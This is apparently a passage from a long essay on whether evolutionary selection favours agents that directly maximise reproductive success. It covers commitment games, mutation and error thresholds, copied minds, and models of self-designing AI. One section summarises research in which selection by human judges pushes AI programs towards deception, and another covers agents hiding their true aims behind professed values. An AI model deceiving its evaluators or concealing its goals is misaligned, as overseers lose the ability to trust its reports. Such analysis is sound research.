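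The proof assumes that earnings are risky, that returns diminish with size, and that a firm closes when its capital runs out. To replace the profit maximisers, the cautious firms must also attract investors, which they can do if firms differ enough in productivity that the best ones earn more than investors require. In that case, nearly all surviving firms will eventually be ones that did not maximise profit. But if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximisers, though each of these would still eventually fail.

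"Eventually" may be a very long time. A firm might have reserves that run out after five bad years in a row but fill up again after one good year. If each year has a one-in-five chance of being bad, the firm will last about 3,900 years on average. Long before then, it could lose its market to faster-growing rivals or take over theirs.

Blume and Easley warn against treating markets as biology, since nothing in a market corresponds well to genes or to their transmission from parent to child. Their traders live forever and never change their rules, whereas a family's rules last only if they are passed on to children. Births also differ from dividends, because a child stays in the lineage and can have children of its own, while a dividend leaves the firm. A family's spending on comfort is the closest counterpart to a dividend. A lineage can also spread across many households and countries whose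 luck is largely separate, while a firm has one set of accounts.

The arithmetic of compound growth does apply here. A lineage that keeps a fixed store of grain and uses up every surplus will eventually meet a famine that outlasts the store, and if all its members live in the same valley, the lineage will die out. To last, a direct maximiser would have to aim at the long-run growth of her type's share, which sometimes means having fewer children this generation than she could. Alchian's point also applies, so until someone pursues that goal, the winners will be whichever existing types happen to come closest to it.

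## Can it pay not to aim at success?

How fast a lineage grows depends partly on how other people treat its members, and they may treat them differently according to what they seem to want. Creatures with other goals may therefore have an advantage over those that aim directly at reproductive success. Drives can also do better than a direct aim at descendants when information is poor, but the advantage from how others treat them would exist even if the direct maximiser knew everything and never made a mistake, because other people could still predict her behaviour.

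### Dividing ten units

Suppose two people have ten units of food to divide and will never meet again. One of them, the proposer, suggests a division in whole units. If the other, the responder, accepts, they share the food that way. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Economists call this the ultimatum game.

A responder who aims to maximise her descendants will accept a single unit, because one is more than none. A proposer who knows this will offer her one unit and keep nine. Another responder gets so angry at unfair treatment that she refuses anything less than five. If the proposer knows that, his best offer is five. The maximiser could also threaten to refuse low offers, but the proposer wouldn't believe her.

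The outcome depends on what the proposer knows. If he can't tell the two types apart and refusers are rare, he offers everyone one unit. Refusers angrily turn it down and get nothing. If refusers instead make up more than four-ninths of responders, he does better by offering everyone five units, and maximisers get as much as refusers.

| What proposers know | Refuser's average | Maximiser's average |
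|---|---|---|
| They always recognise the type | 5 | 1 |
| They recognise it half the time; refusers are rare | 2.5 | 1 |
| They recognise it one time in ten; refusers are rare | 0.5 | 1 |
| They never recognise it; refusers are rare | 0 | 1 |
| They never recognise it; refusers are common | 5 | 5 |

While refusers are rare, they do better than maximisers only if proposers recognise them more than a fifth of the time. Once refusers are common, they do better if there is any chance of recognition, because proposers then offer five to anyone they don't recognise and one to known maximisers.

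Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, call this sort of behaviour "rationally irrational". Being committed to turning down food can raise fitness, even though the act of turning it down lowers fitness. They add that the advantage may vanish if proposers can choose their partners, since they would rather deal with someone who accepts less.

With honesty, the choice of partners has the opposite effect. In a simple version of the trust game, one player has three euros and can keep them or give them to the other player. If she gives them away, they double to six, and the other player decides how much to send back. A player who cares only about his own money would keep all six, so nobody who knows this about him gives him anything. A player who would feel too guilty to send back less than four receives the six, returns four and keeps two. His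 partner ends up with four euros instead of three, and will choose him again over the selfish player.

### Anger and guilt as commitments

The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on this idea. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of blushing, which may embarrass a liar but helps people who are known to blush when others need to trust them. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's 1988 book, which argues that guilt stops people from cheating even when they calculate that they would gain from it. Anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so does them more harm than good.

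One difficulty is that somebody could look honest without being honest. In the ten-unit game, an impostor who looks like a refuser but would accept anything does at least as well as a real refuser. If impostors multiplied until they were more than five-ninths of the people who looked like refusers, proposers would go back to offering one unit. Frank answers that the signs of emotion come from automatic bodily reactions, such as a rush of adrenaline. A person who could control these reactions might lie safely, but would react more slowly to a predator. The ability to fake therefore carries a disadvantage, though good actors and successful swindlers show that faking is possible.

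*Emotions as strategic signals* makes the more basic objection that Frank relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximisation", in which rational people keep to a bargain even when breaking it would serve them better. It argues that no consistent mathematics can describe games that allow this. But the angry responder doesn't have to act against her own preferences. She would rather have nothing than accept one unit, so refusing is what she most prefers, even though it lowers her fitness.

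Many people do seem to have such preferences. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 60–70% of responders reject unfair offers in the ordinary ultimatum game. In a version where responders who refused got nothing but the proposer still kept their share, 30–40% refused, and the rate was similar when the proposer would never find out. A person who was only bluffing would have taken the money. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, people refuse less often when a computer has chosen the offer, and chimpanzees do not reject unfair offers as people do. These findings show that angry threats to refuse are often real, though they don't prove that anger evolved because it wins better offers.

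### Preferences that beat payoff maximisation

Economists have asked more generally which preferences would survive selection. In their models, people choose what they most want, but their numbers grow according to their payoffs, which are what each encounter adds to their fitness. A payoff maximiser wants exactly what increases her fitness. Everyone else has some distortion, such as spite, generosity or overconfidence.

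*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002; final version 2007) proves that selection will almost never leave a population of only payoff maximisers. The proof assumes that people can see each other's preferences, that each person does what best satisfies her own preferences, given what everyone else does, and that types with higher payoffs become more common. It also assumes that actions vary smoothly, like the size of a harvest, and that no one is at the limit of what she can do.

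The proof compares two effects of a slight distortion. The distortion moves a person's behaviour away from what is best for her, which lowers her payoff only slightly because payoffs are nearly flat close to a maximum. It also changes how other people respond to her, and that effect is usually much larger. Their response may help or harm her, but if slight overconfidence harms her, slight underconfidence will generally help.

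One of their examples works well as a story about two fruit growers. Suppose the price a grower gets, in thousands of pounds a tonne, is 15 minus 1 for each tonne she grows and minus ½ for each tonne the other grows. If both judge prices correctly, each grows 6 tonnes and earns £36,000. Now let one of them overestimate the price by *τ* thousand pounds. She grows more, and her rival, expecting this, cuts back. Her earnings in thousands of pounds are about

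36 + 0.4*τ* − 0.25*τ*²

For a small *τ*, the gain from her rival cutting back exceeds the cost of her mistake. At *τ* = 0.8, she earns about £36,160 and her rival £34,730. Her advantage over growers with accurate judgement is less than half a per cent, but that is enough if selection continues for long enough. Growers who judge the price correctly eventually die out, and everyone left overestimates it by about £790. Because everyone now grows too much, each earns only about £34,900, less than before the mistake spread.

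The theorem doesn't apply when other people's actions make no difference to a person's payoff, because there is then no response for her to influence and distortion only does harm. It also doesn't cover games with just a few possible actions, though similar results hold for some of them. Nor does it cover endlessly repeated games, where there may be too many possible equilibria to predict how people would respond. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which distortion will survive, and spite may do better than kindness.

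The advantage shrinks as preferences become harder to see. Heifetz and colleagues calculate that if the overconfident growers can see each other's preferences in only half of their encounters, the surviving overestimate falls from £790 to about £400. If they can see them in one encounter in ten, it falls to about £80. It disappears only if they can never see them.

They also let people pretend to be more overconfident than they are. If pretending costs nothing, others ignore how overconfident people look, and the distortion brings no advantage. If it has a cost, selection favours a mix of real and pretended overconfidence. At a moderate cost, the growers appear to overestimate the price by about £790 but really overestimate it by about £630. When pretending costs a quarter as much, they appear to overestimate it by a similar amount but really do so by only about £400.

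### How much do others need to see?

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya study games with a limited number of actions. They match people at random, allow every possible preference, and vary the chance that players see what their opponents want. If players always see this, an outcome can last only if no other way of playing together would give them greater reproductive success. For example, in a game where a player always does better by cheating, people who cooperate only with each other can displace people who always cheat.

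If players never see each other's preferences, a lasting outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in payoffs, where no player could gain by changing only their own behaviour. Players then behave as payoff maximisers would, whatever their preferences. Both conclusions mostly hold if players almost always or almost never see each other's preferences, but a bad equilibrium can become unstable when there is even a tiny chance of seeing them.

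Suppose hunters meet in pairs, and each can either catch a hare, worth 1, or go after a stag. If both go after the stag, each gets 2, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. If everyone hunts hares, nobody gains by switching alone. But suppose that in one meeting out of twenty, each hunter can see exactly what the other is like. A new type of hunter could go after the stag when it recognised its own kind and hunt hares otherwise. It would never do worse than the others and would sometimes do better.

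Rare but certain information about others can change behaviour when frequent, vague hints do not. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if people's signals about each other are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one where anybody who departs loses by it) is stable, however often the signals arrive. A hunter who goes after the stag on a vague hint about her partner, for example, will usually hunt it alone.

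Direct maximisers do not clearly lose in the hunting example, however. A maximiser who recognised another would hunt stags with her, since neither has any reason to back out. Maximisers are at a disadvantage only where each would be tempted to break the arrangement, as in the trust game.

### When like meets like

Other preferences can win even when nobody can see them. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, assume a large population whose members interact in pairs with their preferences hidden. Unlike in earlier models, people of the same type may meet more often than by chance, because they are relatives or neighbours, or share a school or religion. The index of assortativity, *σ*, measures this tendency, from 0 if people meet at random to 1 if everyone meets only their own type.

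A rare new type earns the following average payoff when its members take some action *x*:

(1 − *σ*) × (payoff from *x* when others behave as usual) + *σ* × (payoff from *x* when the other person also does *x*)

If the existing population already maximises this quantity, no newcomer can do better by behaving differently. Alger and Weibull show that people who want to maximise this quantity are stable against any type that would act differently, as long as there is always a single best action. They call such a person *Homo moralis* because the second part of the formula resembles Kant's question of what would happen if everyone did the same. If newcomers of every sort can arise, any type that settles on a single behaviour that does not maximise this quantity loses ground to some newcomer.

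Suppose two people each get 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both cheat, and if only one cheats, the cheat gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. The stable type always cheats if *σ* is a quarter or less and always cooperates if *σ* is two-thirds or more. For full siblings who each take their preferences from one parent at random, *σ* is a half, and the stable type cooperates two-thirds of the time. People who care only about their own payoff would always cheat, and would become a smaller share of the population wherever *σ* is more than a quarter.

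Whether this is a second defeat for maximisers depends on what they maximise. Alger and Weibull remark that their formula can be read as the average inclusive fitness of a rare new type. A selfish payoff maximiser ignores the chance that the other person is of her own type, but a direct fitness maximiser who counted her type's success would include it and behave just as *Homo moralis* does. So their result shows what a winner would have to aim at. The stronger case against maximisers comes from encounters in which other people can tell what they are aiming at, because even the right goal can then be a handicap.

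### Could a maximiser bind herself?

Frank's title asks whether *Homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, would want a conscience if he could choose his own preferences. He should want one if it brought him better partners. A direct maximiser who understood bargaining might commit herself by signing a contract that fined her heavily for accepting less than five units, or by sending an agent with strict orders. She might even train herself to be angrier.

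People do use such devices, but less ruthlessly than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) ran an experiment with 288 students in Germany. Pairs divided twelve euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got two and the responder nothing. In two of the three versions, responders could first announce a minimum that they could not later lower. A responder facing a proposer who cared only about money should have demanded ten, but none did. Their average demand was 6.4 euros, which was close to an equal split but well above what responders insisted on in the version without commitment. When commitment was possible, almost every pair reached an agreement in the later rounds.

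The students may have demanded so little because they cared about fairness, or because they expected proposers to punish greed. A maximiser would care only about the punishment. If proposers were angry enough to take two euros rather than give in, she too might do best by asking for half, and her advantage over the students would be small.

A maximiser who binds herself may stop being one, depending on how she does it. If she signs a contract, she keeps her goal but has fewer options. If she gives herself a fierce temper about unfair offers, she stops pursuing fitness when she receives one, but can still plan everything else around fitness. If she replaces her goal altogether, say by becoming sincerely devoted to her friends however much that harms her descendants, she is no longer a direct maximiser. She would stay devoted even when it stopped helping her reproduce, and if she were ready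 to change back, her friends would have less reason to trust her. If her children inherit the devotion but not the original goal, her family may flourish while the number of maximisers falls.

She would have no reason to go that far if limited commitments worked just as well. Most decisions that affect how many descendants she has, such as when to start a family or how much grain to store, do not depend on whether a rival can read her motives. So the best design might be a maximiser with a few commitments that she cannot escape. This design would fail if other people could judge only her general character and not her particular promises. A husband may reasonably worry about a wife whose loyalty has exceptions. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that this is why people care so much about sincerity.

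Better technology could make both partial and complete commitments easier to check. Bostrom speculates that advanced minds might use scanning and control over their own motives to prove that they had joined an alliance permanently. If a war broke out between such alliances, each would bargain for the support of agents who had not yet chosen a side. Some of his eudaemonic agents could get good terms from the eventual winner, and their allies could not betray them afterwards. Binding promises on both sides would protect these agents even if they were less efficient than their rivals. But those who joined the losing side might not survive.

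### Hanson's press secretary

In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson revises his prediction and suggests that maximisers would hide their aim. He still thinks it makes sense for agents to know, somewhere inside themselves, that they want long-term evolutionary influence. But he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on other people, and who would be foolish to announce that her employer cares only about influence.

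Professed values also show which groups someone belongs to. Agents gain influence by forming coalitions, whose members promote one another, and different coalitions need different values to mark their members. Hanson therefore expects agents to profess different values and to treat some of them as sacred, as people do now. He now expects values after much more evolution to be closer to present human ones than he had thought.

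The revision concerns mainly what future agents will say. An agent who professes a love of music to please her allies, but gives up music whenever it would reduce her influence, is still a maximiser. Hanson accepts that when others can watch an agent's decisions closely, her deeds must match her words more closely, or they will accuse her of hypocrisy. If they could also inspect her motives, as Bostrom imagines, they would discover the hidden calculation. She might then do better by actually holding the values she professes. Heifetz and colleagues' growers support this, since the harder it is to pretend, the more of the disposition is real.

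### Would display save art and play?

People dance, joke and write poetry, though these activities seem useless. Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors already did many such things, so he doubts that recent changes in our surroundings explain them. A common explanation is that they are costly signals, which advertise qualities that others can't easily see, such as health, intelligence, wealth or good allies. If future agents also need to advertise these qualities, art and play might survive the competition.

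A signal of this kind works when faking it takes more work than sending it honestly. Suppose a witty person can write a good comic poem in ten hours, while a dull person would need a hundred. If a reputation for wit is worth fifty hours of work, the witty person gains forty hours by writing one, but the dull person would lose fifty, so he doesn't try. Readers can therefore take a good poem as evidence of wit.

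Bostrom's reasons for doubting that display would last included asexual copying, the worthlessness of some displays, and easy auditing. A signal is reliable if it is hard to fake, even if an honest sender can produce it easily. If the witty person could prove her wit in a one-hour exam that no dull person could pass, she would gain forty-nine hours instead of forty. People who still wrote poems only to prove their wit would fall behind.

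The argument is weaker if readers want the poem itself, because they may then pay the poet for her work, and a certificate will not satisfy them. But the readers then have the same problem, since they spend resources on pleasure while their rivals spend them on growth. Unless poetry gives them something useful in return, such as rest or company that makes them work better, selection will act against their taste for it.

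Close inspection makes honest partners easier to recognise, so sincere loyalty may become more valuable. But it also removes one reason for showing off, and much of what people enjoy may have begun as showing off. Even if display survived, it might take the form of gang violence or expensive fashion. Bostrom says a future signal might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

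## What does mutation do, in genes and in copied minds?

Mutation, in the broad sense that includes children not keeping their parents' values, affects displacement in two ways. It produces the first direct maximisers, and it later turns some of their descendants into other types. Direct maximisers may therefore bargain well, survive droughts and raise large families, but still become rarer if their children grow up wanting something else. Genes pass from parent to child very accurately but might take an extremely long time to produce an explicit goal of reproductive success. A person can learn that goal from others in an afternoon, but her children may drop it just as quickly.

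### Where would the first maximisers come from?

Nobody knows how many genetic changes it would take to give people an inborn goal of long-run reproductive success. People would need a way to represent descendants several generations away, some idea of which acts produce such descendants, and weaker versions of the drives that compete with the goal. Most of these traits would be new, and some would be useless or harmful without the others.

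Genes that depend on one another have to spread one after another. In Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread, or about 19,000 years in humans. A second gene that depends on it can start to spread only after that. Ten such genes in sequence would take about 190,000 years, not counting the wait for each mutation to appear. By Haldane's rule, each mutation would have only about a 6% chance of lasting, so it would typically have to arise about 17 times. Each step would also have to be an improvement by itself.

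If one woman happened to have all ten genes, sexual reproduction would break up the set. With a partner who had none of them, she would pass all ten to only one child in 1,024.

Teaching avoids these obstacles because people already have what the goal requires, such as the ability to plan decades ahead. But people are unreliable at passing on what they have learned. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million bases (the "letters" of DNA) in each generation. Even if a trait depended on a million bases and an error in any of them destroyed it, only about 1% of children would lose it to new errors, and parents rarely pass on their values that reliably.

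Yudkowsky uses corporations to show how poor inheritance limits selection. Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who cannot be copied into a new company. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection can build up over only about four generations before they are lost. *The Selfish Machine* makes a similar point about AI systems, arguing that Lewontin's three conditions are only the minimum for natural selection and that cases differ in, among other things, how faithfully they copy.

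This objection is weaker against a simple goal than against a complicated design. Evolving an eye requires accumulating thousands of small improvements, but "leave as many descendants as you can" fits in one sentence. Children can easily learn that sentence accurately, but it is much less certain that they will still want to follow it at 25.

### How much loss can a type survive?

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes a model with two types. The first reproduces faster, but some of its offspring are of the second type, which never produces the first. Whether the first type lasts depends on its replacement rate, which is the number of offspring it leaves multiplied by the fraction that are also of the first type.

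Suppose that maximisers leave 1 + *s* children for every one that other people leave, and that a share *u* of the maximisers' children lose the goal and live like everyone else. If other people's children never take up the goal, maximisers can spread only if

(1 + *s*)(1 − *u*) > 1

With an advantage of 5% and a loss of 2%, the left-hand side is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. A small group of maximisers therefore gains on everyone else by 2.9% a generation. As they become common, the population's average growth rises, until it matches their own replacement rate and they stop gaining. This happens when their share reaches

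1 − *u*(1 + *s*)/*s*

which in this case is 58%. If 5% of the children lose the goal instead of 2%, the replacement rate is 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the maximisers disappear even though they have more children than anyone else. They go very slowly, however. Once they are very rare, their share halves about every 277 generations, or 7,000 years.

| Maximisers' advantage | Final share if 2% of children lose the goal | Final share if 10% lose it | Loss at which they disappear |
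|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 58% | 0 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 78% | 0 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 96% | 80% | 50% |

A small advantage is therefore useless to a type whose children often change their minds, while a group with twice as many children as its neighbours can lose nearly half of them. (Some people do leave high-fertility groups, so both numbers matter in practice.)

Biologists use "error threshold" for the point at which the faster type disappears. The type's share falls gradually to zero as it nears that point, a decline that Bull and colleagues compare to walking from mountains down to a plain. With a 5% advantage, each extra percentage point of loss lowers the maximisers' final share by 21 points until none are left, from 58% to 37% to 16% to zero. The population as a whole survives the error threshold, and dies out only if even the best type leaves less than one true-to-type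 offspring per parent.

When maximisers settle at 58% of the population, people with other goals still make up 42%. But the original families without the maximisers' goal lose about 2.8% of their share in each generation, and maximisers' children who lack the goal replace them. After a few hundred generations, almost everyone who lives for art or friendship would be descended from maximisers. Whether this counts as displacement depends on whether one wanted to preserve the original families, which would be nearly gone, or their tastes, which would be as common as ever.

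The result also changes if people can take up the goal later. Bull and colleagues show that even a small flow back to the first type removes the strict threshold. Suppose again that the advantage and the loss are both 5%, but that one in a thousand of other people's children becomes a maximiser. The maximisers then settle at about 11% of the population instead of disappearing. In a small, closed community where nobody can regain the goal, chance will sooner or later eliminate it, even when the loss is below the threshold.

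A trait with many parts is easier to lose. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) shows mathematically that the longer a genome is, the lower the error rate per unit it can tolerate, and reports that measurements of RNA viruses have confirmed this. The same arithmetic applies to a way of life. If a 5% advantage depends on fifty habits and beliefs, and losing any one destroys the advantage, the way of life can persist only if children have at most about a 0.1% chance of losing each one. A maximiser would therefore do better to teach her children only a few habits and beliefs.

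### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the effects of selection and mutation on any trait:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring

The covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring than average. The second term weights parents by their number of offspring. When the maximisers with a 5% advantage and a 2% loss make up half the population, selection raises their share by 1.22 percentage points in a generation and lapsed children lower it by 1.02 points, for a net gain of 0.20 points. At 58%, the two effects are both 1.18 points and cancel out.

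*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies the equation to fitness itself, defined as the immediate rate of reproduction. Without mutation, the second term is zero, and the equation becomes a simple version of Fisher's theorem that leaves out sex and competition. Average fitness then rises until only the fastest-reproducing of the original types remain. When mutation is frequent, the second term can outweigh the first, and average fitness may fall.

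### When slower types win

A type that reproduces more slowly can therefore displace a faster one if fewer of its offspring mutate into something else. Suppose that strict planners have 20% more children than ordinary people, but 15% of their children give up planning and have families of ordinary size. People who simply love big families have 10% more children than ordinary people, but only 3% of their children do not share that love. The planners' replacement rate is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, and the family-lovers' is 1.1 × 0.97 = 1.067. The family-lovers will displace the planners, even though the planners have more children.

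A type can also withstand mutation if its mutations do little harm. Biologists picture designs as points on a landscape, where height is the rate of reproduction and each mutation is a step sideways. One step may lead far down from a narrow peak, but only slightly down from the top of a broad hill. When mutations are common, organisms on a low, broad hill can therefore outgrow those on a higher, narrow peak, an effect known as "survival of the flattest".

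Harris gives a formula for this effect. Suppose organisms at the top of a narrow peak leave three offspring each, while those at the top of a hill ten times as wide leave two. If a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, and designs vary in only one dimension, the population on the peak multiplies by 1.85 each generation and the one on the hill by 1.90.

Claus Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, tested the idea with small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation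 rates. In every pair, the faster type won when the mutation rate was low, and the slower type won when it was high enough.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the contests and confirmed the main result, though one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern. They also found that the outcome depended on the random order in which programs first got to run, which the original experiment had kept fixed for each pair. When they varied this order, the slower type usually needed a higher mutation rate to win, on average about two mutations per copy. Even RNA viruses, which mutate unusually fast, have about one mutation per copy or fewer, so Comas and colleagues doubted that the effect would appear in natural viruses.

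Two years later, an experiment produced it in a virus, but only with drugs that cause mutations. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) compared two populations of a virus that infects animals. The first contained the fastest-growing individuals but also many that grew very badly, whereas most of the second were close to average. The first won under ordinary conditions. As the researchers added more of a mutagenic drug, its lead shrank, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre the second won. A different mutagen gave the same trend.

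To check that the second population was more robust, Sanjuán and colleagues grew 24 lines from each population for about 25 generations. They repeatedly restarted every line from a very small number of viruses so that selection had little effect. Harmful mutations accumulated in both populations, but the first lost more of its ability to grow. They estimated that an average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in the first population as in the second, and found no clear difference in how often such mutations occurred.

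Other systems behave similarly. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes two competing plant pathogens. The slower but more robust one won only when researchers exposed the infected plants to ultraviolet light. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks that copied themselves with many errors evolved so that fewer of their mutations were lethal.

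*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that robustness is itself part of fitness when mutations are frequent, although the phrase "survival of the flattest" can suggest that the less fit type wins. The paper must be right if fitness means long-run success, because the losing type reproduced faster but its descendants did not.

It is unclear how much mutation would harm direct maximisers. They depend heavily on one goal, so a small change to it could have large effects. A daughter who aims for the most children instead of the most descendants may have more than she can feed, and one who decides that only believers count may spend her life seeking converts. People with many drives have some protection, because someone who doesn't care about babies may still have them through a love of sex or a wish to please her parents. However,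 a direct maximiser would see that her children's values affected her success, and would try to pass on her goal. She could choose a partner who shared it, live among people who approved of it and correct her children's misunderstandings. If this reduced the loss from 5% to 2%, direct maximisers would become a majority instead of slowly disappearing.

### Minds that copy exactly

Human parents can't copy their values into their children, but uploads could copy their entire minds. Bostrom thinks advanced societies could reduce random copying errors to almost nothing. Error-correcting codes can detect and repair damaged data, and an upload could check several times that a copy was identical before running it. Even biological parents might screen embryos for mutations, or avoid the reshuffling of genes by cloning themselves.

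Yudkowsky describes a stricter safeguard that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed for tiny self-copying machines. If designers encrypt the building instructions so that changing one bit scrambles all of them, a copying error will produce a useless machine rather than a slightly different one. If every surviving machine has the same instructions, the covariance between instructions and reproductive success in Price's equation is zero.

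Errors can still spread without changing the instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a badly built robot arm that builds other arms with the same fault. Yudkowsky expects faults of this kind to matter little. He imagines one that lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The faulty machines would need about 100 million generations, or more than 3,000 years, to double their numbers relative to the others. The machines would run out of material long before that, and selection would then almost stop unless old machines regularly died and made room for new ones. Selection would also almost stop among uploads who never aged and had no space for more copies.

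Random error is only one source of change. Bostrom says that an upload who combines modules from several minds, or adds a new ability, may develop a character nobody predicted. Ordinary learning can change people too. After twenty years in business, an exact copy of a devoted musician might care only about copying herself. Preventing every such change might require a static society that banned personal experiments and social reform, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

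He suggests a partial remedy, which he calls a safety pact. Before changing her mind, an upload could make a copy of herself and give it the power to reverse the change if it disapproved. This would work best against large, sudden changes. If each year's version approved the next, a century of small changes could still produce a mind the first version would have hated. She could avoid this by always having the original copy judge the changes, but that copy would understand less and less about the world. Employers would face a similar choice between copying an old backup, whose character they know, and copying the current, more experienced version.

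Preventing new maximisers from appearing would also be useless if some already existed, as Bostrom assumes they do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point. Selection may need many generations of accurate inheritance to build something complicated, but only one step to favour a type that already exists. In the commenter's example, one self-copying machine loses the circuit that stops such machines from multiplying. Its offspring could then multiply without limit, although no new ability has evolved.

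Exact copying would help maximisers, because it would protect their goals as well as everyone else's. The maximisers with a 5% advantage reach only 58% of the population if 2% of their offspring lose that goal, but their share approaches 100% if none do. Unreliable inheritance keeps other goals alive among humans, and error correction would remove that protection. Random mutation could still help a type adapt, so perfect copiers might fall behind rivals that kept changing. Selection doesn't reliably find the best compromise between accurate copying and adaptability. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* reports that when digital organisms' mutation rates could evolve, they did not settle at the levels best for long-term adaptation.

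### Descendants by design

Uploads and AI systems might also design their successors instead of copying themselves or waiting for useful accidents. Harris models AI systems that do this. Each program proposes successors, which may have almost nothing in common with it, and people decide how much computing power each program gets, which Harris calls its fitness. Apart from copies, no line returns to an earlier design, so he represents all possible histories as an infinite branching tree.

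A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose one program is allowed three successors, but they are so badly designed that each of them, and each of their descendants, gets only one. Another program is allowed two successors, and so is every program descended from it. After ten rounds, the first line still has three members and the second has 1,024.

Harris measures this by the "lineage exponent", the long-run growth of everything descended from a program. It is the geometric mean, over all rounds, of the arithmetic mean fitness of the program's descendants in each round. The exponent is closer than Harris's "fitness" to fitness in the long-run sense. A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than the original program's, because the original's exponent already reflects the best that any of its descendants can do. If every program has a well-defined exponent, a branch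 whose exponent falls below that of the first program will eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population.

This process does not guarantee progress. If the first program can design only a successor slightly worse than itself, and that successor designs one worse still, fitness may fall towards zero. Even a capable program may design something worse than itself, because good designers can fail and a weaker successor might be a necessary step towards a better one.

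Harris considers two conditions that limit the damage. The first is that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself. This sets a lower limit on long-run growth, but average fitness may still rise and fall forever. The second, stronger condition is that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach. Almost the whole population ends up as locked copies with fitness close to that value.

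The reason is that locked copies preserve every success. Suppose that a new program has a fitness of 3 and leaves one locked copy, but all its redesigned successors are useless. A million locked copies of an older program with a fitness of 2 already exist. The ratio of new copies to old ones grows by half each round, so the new copies outnumber the old after 35 rounds. Without locking, the new program's design would have been lost as soon as it was found.

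If fitness has no upper limit, this can fail. A new program may be so successful that its successors outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though most of those successors are useless. If that keeps happening, useless programs can repeatedly make up a large part of the population while average fitness keeps reaching new highs.

Harris's theorem predicts that the winners will be whichever reachable programs get the most computing power. These programs need not want to reproduce, and might instead enjoy solving equations. If people reward programs partly for seeming useful, the winners may also be good at deception. Harris shows that when usefulness and deception add separately to fitness, and programs inherit them independently, selection drives both to their maximum. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests. Programs might still exploit these tests, but would not be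 specifically rewarded for fooling human judges.

The model leaves out much of what could decide a contest between real agents. Its programs don't bargain, form alliances or respond to their rivals, and unlike Bostrom's uploads, which exchange modules, they can't merge designs. The locking condition also requires a copy to remain as fit as the original forever. That is unlikely if the work changes or competitors improve. For example, a perfect copy of this year's best accountant may be unemployable in ten years.

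Direct maximisers might have an advantage here over adaptation-executors, whose locked drives could stop helping them reproduce. A direct maximiser could lock only her goal and let her copies change their methods. But she would need a way to keep the goal fixed while the rest of the mind went on learning, and Bostrom's doubts about growth and enhancement apply to this goal as much as to any other value.

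## Is selection for wanting children visible today, and how fast is it?

Researchers can measure selection among living people, though they can't yet observe it among copied minds. If people who want more children have more of them, and their children tend to share that desire, each generation should contain a larger share of such people. Studies of twins, DNA and family records show that family size runs in families and that some genetic variants are slowly becoming rarer. It is much less clear that selection is spreading a desire for children.

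### How much do genes matter?

In 1930 Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. The effect roughly halved from mother to grandmother, as we would expect if genes caused it, because relatedness halves too. Doubling 0.21 gives a heritability of about 0.4.

Daughters may also copy their mothers, so later researchers turned to twins. Identical twins share more of their genes than fraternal twins do, so if they also have more similar numbers of children, genes are the likely reason. However, identical twins may also influence each other more. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, review these studies and put the heritability of family size in modern populations at 0.2 to 0.4. *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science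 Research* gives heritabilities of up to 0.5 for number of children, childlessness and age at first birth.

Heritability can also change quickly. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, it was close to zero before most couples limited their families, then rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 while birth rates were falling. Collins and Page suggest that existing genetic differences had new effects under the new conditions. A woman with little interest in babies might have had eight anyway in 1850, but once she could choose, her lack of interest affected how many she had.

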